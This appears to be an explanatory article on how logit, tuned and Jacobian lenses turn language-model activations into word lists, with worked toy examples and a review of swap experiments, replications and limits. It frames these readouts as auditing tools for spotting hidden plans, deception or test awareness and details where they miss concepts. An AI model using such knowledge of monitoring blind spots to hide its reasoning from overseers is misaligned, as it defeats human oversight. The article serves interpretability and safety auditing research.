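# What single-token vocabulary readouts of language models can and cannot show

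## How does a vocabulary readout turn an activation into words?

A vocabulary readout takes the numbers that a language model holds at one point in its computation and turns them into a ranked list of words or word pieces. For a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the list might begin with "spider" even though that word has not appeared in the text. Safety researchers use these lists to look for things a model's output leaves out, such as a plan, an intention to deceive, or signs that the model has recognised that it is being tested.

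The word lists take little compute to produce, and anyone can read them. How much we can conclude from them depends on how the readout turns numbers into words, a calculation simple enough to follow by hand.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that yield to a majority, have between 128,256 and 262,144. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation.

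Inside the model, each token position has its own vector, a list of numbers. The largest GPT-2 uses 1,600 numbers per vector, and newer models use several thousand. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and a stack of layers then updates it. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

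Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything the attention and MLP blocks of layers 1 to ℓ have added)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A vocabulary readout describes an activation, h_ℓ, which is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position.

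After the last layer L, the model has to get from a vector to probabilities. First a normalisation step, norm, rescales the vector to a standard size. Then the model multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is as long as the activation. Multiplying a row by the activation, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a single score for that token, its logit. The more closely the activation points along a token's row, the higher that token's logit. Finally the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the scores become positive numbers that sum to one:

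output = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only the tokens "spider", "eight" and "the", and its activations have three numbers. Suppose also that the rows of W_U are (1, 0, 0) for "spider", (0, 1, 0) for "eight" and (0, 0, 1) for "the", and that there is no normalisation. A final activation of (2, 1, 0) then gives the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.67 for "spider", 0.24 for "eight" and 0.09 for "the".

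### The logit lens

Nothing in this recipe requires the activation to come from the last layer. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger tried it on the others: nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took activations from the middle of GPT-2 and put them through the same final steps. The name for this trick is the logit lens:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) writes the final activation as h_ℓ plus the updates that all later layers add. Setting those updates to zero leaves the formula above, so the logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if every layer after ℓ contributed nothing.

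In GPT-2, the early top guess for the token after "GPT-3, an aut" was "oreceptor", and later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". Guesses across the middle layers were similarly wrong but sensible, and they got closer to the final output in later layers. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why this works. First, because each layer adds to its input, the easiest thing for it to learn is to leave that input unchanged, which tends to keep the same directions in use from one layer to the next. Second, training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

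Neither reason guarantees a meaningful readout. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could carry out the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating the vector at every layer, and the lens would then return nonsense. nostalgebraist also warned that this type of readout gives "some of what is going on, not all of it". The activations probably hold other information that scores over tokens cannot express.

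The toy model can reproduce the rotation problem. An earlier layer might hold the same content with the first two coordinates swapped, making the activation (1, 2, 0), and later layers would swap them back. The logit lens does not undo the swap, so it gives "eight" a probability of 0.67 and "spider" 0.24. This list is wrong even though the content is intact, and it looks as orderly as the right one, so a reader could not spot the mistake from the list alone.

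Real models also change their coordinates with depth, though less neatly. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of activations at two layers differ more the farther apart the layers are. They also list several model families for which the logit lens does not reliably produce plausible predictions.

### The tuned lens

Their remedy was to train a correction for each layer. It has two parts. The later layers of a model add something on average, so replacing their updates with zero is a poor guess, and a constant vector b_ℓ takes the place of the zero. A matrix A_ℓ then converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the final layer:

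tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Belrose and colleagues kept the model frozen, ran ordinary text through it, and compared the lens's distribution q at each layer with the model's final distribution p. They measured the mismatch with the KL divergence, the sum over all tokens of p log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions agree. They started A_ℓ as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and adjusted A_ℓ and b_ℓ over 250 training steps to reduce the mismatch. In the toy model, training could find the matrix that swaps the first two coordinates, which would make "spider" the top-ranked token again.

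A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it can hide the intermediate steps an auditor wants to see. For example, when a prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, an activation in the middle layers represents "spider" and the output is "eight". The lens scores better on its training objective if it learns that such activations tend to lead to a number and ranks "eight" first. More generally, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2026) explains in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that a regression gives the best guess of what the final layer will hold, given the current activation, so it picks up whatever later layers usually compute from that activation's content.

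### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, present a lens based on cause and effect. They start by considering how a tiny change to an activation at layer ℓ and position t would affect the final activation after the rest of the model runs. If the change is small enough, the effect is proportional to it, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes the effect completely. The entry in row i and column j is how far coordinate i of the final activation moves for each unit of change in coordinate j of the earlier one.

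In the toy model, the later layers swap the first two coordinates. Raising the second coordinate of the early activation by 0.01 therefore raises the first coordinate of the final activation by 0.01, so the Jacobian has a 1 in row one, column two. Its rows are (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

A nudge at position t can also affect later positions, because attention carries information forward through the text. The method therefore collects derivatives of the final activation at position t and every later position t'. In Nanda's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although "basketball" is a very unlikely next word there. The retrieved fact affects the output a few tokens later, so a derivative that stopped at "Jordan" would miss the effect.

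Next comes an average over three things: the positions t within a prompt, the later positions t', and a collection of prompts.

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t' ≥ t of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text resembling the data on which such models train. The outcome is a single square matrix per layer. Reading an activation then means multiplying by this matrix and finishing as usual:

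Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this readout is the same as the logit lens. In the toy model, J turns the misread (1, 2, 0) back into (2, 1, 0), and the probabilities return to 0.67 for "spider", 0.24 for "eight" and 0.09 for "the".

Computing J_ℓ takes some work, but only once per model. *Anthropic's J-Lens* (2026), an engineer's analysis of the method's computational requirements, describes the procedure. It runs the model forward once for each prompt, then runs backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a network, once for each coordinate of the final activation. Each backward run produces the corresponding row of the Jacobian for every earlier layer.

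Implementations of the published method vary. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the final layer sometimes added noisy words to the lists. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) report in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the public reference code sums over later positions where the formula averages, and that it skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because their activations have unusual statistics. For sequences of equal length, with every pair of positions counting equally, summing instead of averaging only multiplies J_ℓ by a constant, which the normalisation step cancels.

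*J-Space* (2026), an explainer, applies two of the lenses to a small open Gemma model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" become visible after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. In the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top word from layer 22 to layer 24, after which words for body parts such as "legs" and "claws" rank highest. An auditor sees a short list of words like these for each layer, and the list changes with depth. One prompt proves little about which lens is better.

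### What averaging keeps and what it removes

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word when a certain direction is active with the way the model uses that direction in that particular prompt. On the spider prompt, moving the activation towards "spider" also raises the score for "eight", because the answer is a number of legs. In most other texts about spiders, it wouldn't. Averaging over many unrelated prompts keeps the general tendency and dilutes the prompt-specific effects.

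The toy model can illustrate this cancellation. Suppose that in prompt A the later layers exchange the first two coordinates as before, but also add 0.6 times the stored "spider" amount to the coordinate for "the". In prompt B they make the same exchange but subtract that amount. A's Jacobian alone turns the activation (1, 2, 0) into (2, 1, 1.2), which ranks "the" above "eight" because of an effect specific to prompt A. B's Jacobian alone gives (2, 1, −1.2). The average of the two Jacobians gives (2, 1, 0), because the added and subtracted amounts cancel.

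Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, made this exact. For any direction v in the activation space, the strength with which it survives in the averaged matrix is a product of three factors:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first, a(v), is the average size of the effect of a nudge along v on the final activations. The second, ρ_τ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how steady the effect is from one later position to the next. A document's topic has a steady effect, while the effect of the current token's word type changes quickly. The third, ρ_c, also lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the effect agrees across contexts. In the toy example, a nudge along the "spider" direction has an average effect of about 1.17 in each prompt, but only a fraction of 0.86 agrees between the two prompts, which leaves a strength of 1.

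Because the lens averages Jacobians over contexts, a direction can have a large effect in every context and still vanish from the lens if the effect points a different way each time. The averaging that removes noise also removes content that the model uses in heavily context-dependent ways. Ostrow and colleagues also caution that an average of Jacobians may not behave like any of the individual Jacobians.

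According to Nanda, derivatives also suit the purpose because an infinitesimal change to the activation is too small to trigger new processing in later layers. The result therefore reflects what the activation already contains, not what the model would go on to associate with it. But if a prompt has already triggered the processing that leads from "spider" to "eight", the derivative includes that association too, and only the averaging weakens it.

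Other researchers have since estimated the matrix differently. The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, as Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, sorts a layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight averages with weights. The weights are chosen so that the lens recovers known unspoken steps on a set of test questions. The result is still one matrix per layer, and the readout works as before.

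### Lens vectors: reading, steering, ablation and swap

The matrix W_U J_ℓ maps an activation at layer ℓ directly to token scores. Its rows, called lens vectors, are directions in that layer's activation space. The row for a token, v_token, is the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that token now or later. In the toy model, v_spider is (0, 1, 0) and v_eight is (1, 0, 0); in W_U, these two vectors are swapped.

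Researchers use lens vectors in four ways, the first of which is to read an activation. Ignoring normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its lens vector with the activation, and sorting the scores gives a ranked list of tokens. Researchers can also check whether the score of a single chosen word passes a threshold, or look for a small set of lens vectors that together reconstruct as much of the activation as possible. The J-space, discussed later, is based on this last method.

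Scoring a few chosen words takes much less computation than ranking the whole vocabulary. *Anthropic's J-Lens* reports that, on a medium-sized GPT-2, a full list at one layer takes 17 per cent of the computation the model itself uses for a token, while 1,000 chosen words at five layers take less than 2 per cent. The paper also warns that applying softmax only to the chosen words can mislead. Softmax forces the scores to add up to one, so in a watchlist of violent words, one word will get a high share even when the user has asked about the weather in London. The raw scores avoid this problem. Full lists have a milder form of it, because some token ranks first for every activation, whether or not the activation is meaningful.

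Steering adds a lens vector to the activation, with a strength α that the experimenter picks:

h → h + α v

The rest of the model then runs on the altered activation. Ablation goes the other way and removes whatever part of the activation lies along the vector:

h → h − (⟨v, h⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩) v

Here ⟨v, h⟩ is the inner product of v and h. Ablating "spider" from the toy activation (1, 2, 0) leaves (1, 0, 0), and the lens then ranks "eight" first.

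A swap exchanges one concept for another. To swap tokens a and b, place their lens vectors side by side as the two columns of a matrix V. Then work out how much of each vector the activation contains:

c = V⁺ h

The symbol V⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse of V. It returns the pair of amounts with which the two vectors together come closest to h. Plain inner products would not do, because lens vectors of related words overlap and the shared part would count twice. Finally, exchange the two amounts, an operation written σ, and put the difference back into the activation:

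h → h + V(σ(c) − c)

In the toy activation (1, 2, 0), the amounts of "spider" and "eight" are 2 and 1. Swapping them changes the activation to (2, 1, 0), and the lens now gives "eight" 0.67 and "spider" 0.24. The third coordinate stays the same because a swap changes nothing at right angles to the two lens vectors. This makes swapping a more controlled test than adding a new concept on top of the old one. *J-Space* reports that, on a prompt about the legs of a web-spinning animal, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

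A readout's list of words is only an observation. The Jacobian lens builds average causal effects into its directions, but an average doesn't show whether the model uses a word's direction in a particular prompt. To test that, an experimenter has to change the activation through steering, ablation or swaps and see how the output changes.

Whichever matrix a lens uses, each of its vectors belongs to exactly one token, because W_U has one row per token in the vocabulary. Mapping those rows back to an earlier layer with A_ℓ or J_ℓ changes their directions, but not their number or the tokens they stand for. A concept whose name takes two tokens therefore has no lens vector of its own, and neither does a relation between two concepts.

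## Do the words track what the model computes, and does the choice of lens matter?

A list of words is worth reading only if the model uses what the words stand for. Most of the evidence that it does comes from swap experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens. The paper also compares the three lenses.

### Swapping an unspoken step

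In one of these experiments, described in the previous section, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction at every token position, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6. If the "spider" direction had not influenced the answer, the model would have kept answering 8.

They repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, in which the model has to work out one fact before it can look up another. They swapped the true intermediate for a random concept from the same category, and counted a success only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's most likely output. Swaps succeeded on 54 per cent of the questions in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and on 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are rough because there were only 50 questions, and a 95 per cent interval around 70 per cent runs from about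 56 to 81. Still, a swap that merely damaged the activation would rarely produce the one answer that fits the new concept.

The failures are harder to interpret because the model may have reached the answer without the intermediate, or it may store the intermediate along a direction that the lens vector only roughly matches. In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swaps across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and 76 of 192 succeeded. Failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept's lens vector had been only weakly active before the swap. Number swaps (discussed in a later section) never worked at normal strength.

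In two other examples, the swap did more than make the new word appear in the output. Sonnet 4.5 followed the line "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens ranked "fight" highly at the start of the second line, before the model had written any of it. Swapping "fight" for "light" produced "morning light", so the change affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. In the other example, the model was given a history of choices between A and B, was told that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and had to reply with one letter. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" ranked highly at the end of the prompt, and exchanging them between the happy and sad conditions flipped the letter in both directions.

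The spider result might instead arise because the lens vector for "spider" overlaps with the vector for "8", so that swapping in "ant" also adds part of the vector for "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate with direct swaps of the answer, applying each over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate's vector worked only through this overlap, both swaps would take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent.

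Neel Nanda, who works at Anthropic's competitor Google DeepMind, considers a subtler version of this worry in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request. When a prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might never compute "France" as a separate step. It might instead add a general "Frenchness" direction to a "capital city" direction to get "Paris". "France" and "Paris" would then share the Frenchness direction, so swapping either word should work about equally well. Nanda thinks this is unlikely because, in the middle layers of the Claude model, swapping the intermediate word works significantly better than swapping the answer. But in Nanda's replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts. Comparing the swaps therefore supports a separate intermediate step on the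 typical prompt, but not on every prompt.

In an arithmetic example, the Jacobian lens showed each value at the depth where the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. They number layers by percentage of depth. In the lens, 21 reached first place around layer 71, 42 around layer 79, and 49 only in the final layers. To test this without lens vectors, they built a direction for each value from the difference between average activations on prompts with different values, and added it at one layer at a time. Changing the 21 changed the answer only around layer 71, changing the 42 only around layer 79, and changing the 49 only in the last few layers.

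### Three lenses on the same prompts

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with a known intermediate that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. The sets cover two-hop facts, associations, translation, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhyme planning and typing errors. For each prompt, they picked one token position and checked whether the intermediate was among the top k words at any layer. If the intermediate is "spider" and it ranks third in its best layer, it counts as found for k = 3 and above. They combined the results across values of k into one score, which equals 1 if the lens ranks the intermediate first in at least one layer for every prompt.

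The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on two-hop facts and associations, and by a substantial margin on the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest and found almost nothing on associations and rhymes.

In one of their example prompts, the intermediate step is "Mars" and the answer is "red". The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increases. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards, as Nanda's earlier argument about regression predicts. Such an early guess at the output can be of little use to an auditor. On the rhyme prompts, Gurnee and colleagues took the readout at a line break, and the tuned lens mostly returned white space.

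The lenses also differ in how much intervening on their vectors changes the model's output. On two-hop prompts, ablating the Jacobian lens vector for the intermediate answer changed the output distribution about twice as much as ablating the logit or tuned lens vector. Swaps along Jacobian lens vectors also changed the final answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors in all three Claude models.

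Most of the Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens comes from including effects on the output at later positions. Nanda points out that versions using only the effect on the current position's output beat the logit lens by a small margin. Nanda also suspects that the scores miss part of the difference in earlier layers. A word counts as found if it appears at any layer, and an intermediate is often still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well. Gurnee and colleagues themselves call the logit lens very useful in practice. An auditor who has only a logit lens and reads the upper half of the model will see much of what the Jacobian lens would show.

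A more serious limitation of the six sets is that Gurnee and colleagues chose only single-token words as intermediates. The 50 two-hop questions have single-token intermediates too. This is a fair way to rank three lenses that share one vocabulary, but the scores measure only how often a lens finds a step that has a single-token name, not how many of a model's steps have one. If half the steps in some task had no such name, a lens with a perfect score on these sets could still miss that half. The Jacobian lens's success rate falls sharply for longer names, as a later section shows. The experimenters also knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor has to notice it in a list.

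### A failed replication on GPT-2

The logit lens outperformed the Jacobian lens in an independent test on the two smallest GPT-2 models. The test used 60 prompts and measured, at each layer, how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the two lenses differed by one rank.

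An error in the code is unlikely to explain why the logit lens did better. With the identity matrix in place of the averaged Jacobian, the implementation reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched direct numerical estimates to within about one part in a million. The first fit used only 30 text sequences, but refitting on 150 did not change the result. Skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence during fitting improved the typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still did much better.

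However, the Jacobian lens is not meant to predict the next token. Gurnee and colleagues found that it was the worst of the three lenses at this on Sonnet 4.5, behind even the logit lens through most of the network, and they call this "a feature rather than a defect". The directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that best revealed the steps leading to it. So this part of the GPT-2 test agrees with the original paper rather than refuting it.

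The result for later tokens is harder to dismiss. The GPT-2 test also measured how much probability each lens gave to the tokens at the next five positions. On GPT-2 small, at layer 9, the Jacobian lens trailed by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, so it gave the true token a probability several thousand times lower. On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from about 5 nats at the nearest position to about 7 at the farthest. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens mathematically as an expectation over future outputs, concentrated on the near future and on a few concepts. Such a lens should have some success with the next few tokens.

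Part of the explanation may be that most upcoming tokens in ordinary text are commas, spaces and words like "of", while a list such as "spider, legs, web" is useful because it leaves them out. In the GPT-2 experiments, a lens could score well on the next-token measure by producing only filler. When the experimenter set all but the largest 1 per cent of the entries in the Jacobian lens's matrix to zero, the altered lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, yet it had only nine different top words across all 60 prompts, all of them filler. Even after a correction for word frequency, the logit lens still beat the full Jacobian lens on the next-token measure at every layer.

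The GPT-2 test included no prompts with known intermediates and no swaps, so it does not affect the main evidence for the Jacobian lens. It does weaken the idea that the lens predicts the next few words in every model. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and the larger of the two models tested has only 355 million parameters. Nanda replicated the paper's core claims on the far larger Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on just 25 prompts. Anyone using the Jacobian lens on a small model should first check that it can find known intermediates there.

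### Which layers give readable lists

Even in Sonnet 4.5, the lists are readable only in some layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the scores are close to random, and a word that ranks first at one position is hardly more likely than chance to rank first at nearby positions. Both measures rise at around layer 38 and fall again near layer 92, where the lists begin to follow the next output token. Barez and colleagues likewise report that the lens is most informative between 38 and 92 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's depth.

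Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for why the first third of the layers is unreadable. The lens may fail there because an average of derivatives over so many intervening layers poorly describes what an early activation does. Or the early layers may contain only low-level processing of the text, and nothing yet that a word could name.

They do report one sign of a problem with the lens itself. In the early layers, its vectors for the whole vocabulary lie in a small part of the activation space, so the scores of thousands of words rise and fall together and their order conveys little. The older lenses do not help at these depths, because the logit lens gives noise and the tuned lens's better predictions come almost entirely from its constant term, which is the same for every input.

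Gurnee and colleagues tested whether anything changes in the model at layer 38, using an experiment whose main measurement does not use the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' input vectors, varying the proportions from all of one to all of the other. Then they measured where each later activation lay on the line between the activations for the two unblended countries. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions smoothly, so a 40 per cent blend landed roughly 40 per cent of the way along. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one end or the other and switched abruptly when the proportions crossed a threshold, as if the input had been a single country.

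The model therefore does change at about the depth where the lists become readable. But this doesn't show that the earlier layers are empty. If the early activations followed the blend, they carried information about the country, which a word could name. Gurnee and colleagues don't decide between the two explanations. Until someone does, an auditor can't conclude anything from a word's absence in the first third of the layers.

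The last few layers have a different problem, which is that the token the model is about to write can push other concepts out of the list. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Midway through "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers, but in the final layers the top entry became "edly", the next piece of the word. A suspicious word that appears only in these final layers may likewise just be the next word of the output.

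These boundaries may not carry over to other models. According to the newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that Anthropic's released code shows no clear three-part division in open-weight models. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the transitions are more gradual in some models, that sampling only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are, and that they drew the upper boundary somewhat after the fact. The swap results don't depend on sharp boundaries, but an auditor can't assume that the range 38 to 92 fits another model.

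Even within the readable range, some lists make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether these come from noise in the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that readers fail to recognise. They have not measured how often such lists occur.

### The fitting text changes the words

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are both fitted on a collection of texts. Gurnee and colleagues varied theirs and found little effect. Fitting on ten prompts was enough for their lens to beat the other two, and restricting the kind of text brought no meaningful improvement. Those tests measured average success at finding intermediates and average causal effects, and two lenses with the same averages can still give different words for the same activation.

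*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares individual readings from lenses fitted on different languages. For two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, the researchers fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese ones, then applied both to the same activations, taken from the last position of 80 prompts. One prompt asks in Chinese for the capital of the United Kingdom. At layer 26 of Qwen, the top-ranked token is "London" with the English lens and 伦敦, the Chinese name for London, with the Chinese lens.

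Such disagreements are common. Depending on the layer, the top tokens differ on 51 to 80 per cent of prompts in Qwen and 64 to 100 per cent in Ministral. Chance differences between text samples cannot explain this, because two Ministral lenses fitted on separate samples of the same language disagree on at most 10 per cent. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most frequent script across layers was Latin for the English lens and Chinese for the Chinese lens. This split was less common when He and colleagues fitted the lenses on 300 texts.

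A likely reason is that each lens averages over its own texts and so keeps the effect typical of them. Nudging the model towards the concept of London makes it more likely to write "London" in English text and 伦敦 in Chinese text.

This weakens one of Gurnee and colleagues' conclusions. They asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long". They suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English". The swap shows that the direction labelled "big" matters for the answer, but it cannot show that the direction is English, because a lens fitted mostly on English would probably give an English label to a concept of size shared by all languages. Nanda raises the related concern that the vectors for a word and its translation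 probably overlap, and that English tokens may reach the top of the list more easily because their scores vary more. Nanda still leans towards the view that the model represents things in English by default.

To find out what the disagreeing lenses have in common, He and colleagues took apart the unembedding matrix, which every lens uses as its last step. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors into many feature directions with few active at once, on the rows of this matrix. It approximates the row w_v of each token v as an average row μ plus a weighted sum of shared features d_i, with a leftover r_v:

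w_v = μ + Σ_i z_v,i d_i + r_v

If h̃ is the vector that a lens passes to the unembedding matrix, the token's score splits in the same way:

score(v) = h̃·μ + Σ_i z_v,i (h̃·d_i) + h̃·r_v

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution. For the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 points above "insect" in the logit lens. The feature contributions add up to 20.43, leaving a remainder of −0.06. The largest contributions come from features related to software defects. A reader could not tell from the token "bug" alone which meaning was involved.

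He et al. call the feature that contributes most to a lens's top token the dominant feature. The table gives percentages of test prompts at four layers, from the earliest tested to the latest.

| Model | Texts for the two lenses | Different top token (%) | Same dominant feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | English, Chinese | 80, 66, 51, 62 | 26, 70, 75, 70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English, German | 80, 78, 50, 29 | 36, 63, 81, 80 |
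| Ministral-3-8B | English, Chinese | 100, 85, 66, 64 | 44, 78, 76, 66 |
| Ministral-3-8B | English, other English | 8, 1, 1, 4 | 96, 98, 98, 99 |

So two lenses often agree on a feature when they disagree on the word, but not always. A comment posted with an earlier version of *Sparse Readout Prism* gives a much higher figure for English and Chinese, with the same dominant feature on 77 of 80 prompts. In the revised paper, the dominant feature matches on 60 of 80 prompts (75 per cent) at Qwen's best single layer, and on only 26 per cent at the earliest layer tested. When the top tokens differ, the dominant feature still matches in 44 per cent of cases in Qwen and about 60 per cent in Ministral. Using features therefore reduces the dependence on the fitting text but does not remove it. The features also describe only what a lens passes on, so they cannot restore content that the lens's matrix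 has lost.

For an auditor, a change of language is fairly harmless, since "London" and 伦敦 mean the same thing, but a change of meaning would matter more. For the same activation, a lens fitted on texts that often discuss tests and oversight might rank words such as "evaluation" higher than a lens fitted on recipes would. He et al. propose an experiment to test this but have not yet run it. An auditor can already fit a second lens on different text and check whether the suspicious word still ranks high.

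### Why to expect both misses and false positives

Nanda's review is favourable overall. Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the Jacobian lens gives better access to it than the logit lens does. Nanda is more reserved about the lens's practical usefulness. Nanda expects it to help auditors generate hypotheses but not to flag everything important, and would not be surprised if it did not help in a given investigation. Nanda adds that hardly any existing interpretability method can be relied on to flag everything important or to help in every investigation.

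The lens misses some concepts because its vocabulary is limited to single tokens, and Nanda suggests another reason. The lens can find the type of direction that many parts of the model read and write, which has to stay consistent. If only one part writes a concept and only one other part reads it, the two can use a private direction that has little to do with any word.

False positives come from errors in the vectors. Averaging derivatives over general text is a crude way to estimate a direction, so even a concept with a good single-token name gets a somewhat inaccurate vector. In the toy model from the previous section, the true direction for "spider" is (0, 1, 0) and the true direction for "eight" is (1, 0, 0). If the lens estimates the "spider" vector as (0.6, 0.8, 0), then an activation of (1, 0, 0), which contains "eight" and no "spider", gets a "spider" score of 0.6.

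Nanda expects such errors to do more damage in interventions than in reading. If an activation is (0, 1, 0), which is pure "spider", ablating the inaccurate vector leaves (−0.48, 0.36, 0). More than a third of "spider" remains, and the activation now contains a negative amount of "eight". If the model's answer stays the same, the remaining "spider" may be the reason, and if the answer changes, the unintended change to "eight" may have caused it.

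## How much of an activation can a short list of words describe?

A vocabulary readout scores every token in the vocabulary, but an auditor usually looks at only the top ten or twenty-five. The full set of scores retains almost all the information in the activation, most of which is lost in the short list. It is harder to determine whether the short list keeps the part that matters.

### Full scores and short lists

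A language model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its activations have dimensions. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) lists 201,088 tokens and 2,880 dimensions for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, 256,000 and 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B, and 151,936 and 1,536 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each token's score gives one linear equation in the activation's values. For GPT-OSS-120B, 2,880 independent equations would be enough to solve for every value, and the other roughly 198,000 scores would be redundant.

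According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Jacobian lens vectors of a layer typically span the whole activation space, so every direction contributes to at least one score. Normalisation discards the activation's overall length, but in principle the full set of scores determines the rest.

Ranking the tokens loses far more information. In the toy model from the first section, the early activation (1, 2, 0) gives "spider", "eight" and "the" the scores 2, 1 and 0. Anyone who knows the lens vectors can recover the activation from those scores, but not from the ranked list "spider, eight, the", because (1, 50, 0) and (−3, −2, −4) produce the same list.

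In a real vocabulary, a change can be large in total and still leave the top of the list unchanged. Suppose a direction adds 0.1 to the scores of 10,000 tokens, and other content makes each score vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Each score then shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, which is too little to notice. But the average of the 10,000 scores has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so it shifts by ten standard deviations. A probe that averages these scores would detect the direction almost without error.

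If the whole vocabulary has 200,000 tokens with scores like these, about 1.3 of the 10,000 would be in the top 25 by chance. The extra 0.1 raises that number to about 1.8. To see the difference, a reader would have to compare many lists and know which 10,000 tokens to count.

The example is idealised because 200,000 scores computed from a few thousand numbers can't all vary independently. If every pair of the 10,000 scores had a correlation of 0.01, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, which is about as large as the shift. A trained probe can weight the scores so that some of this shared variation cancels, but only an experiment can show how much information it recovers from a real model.

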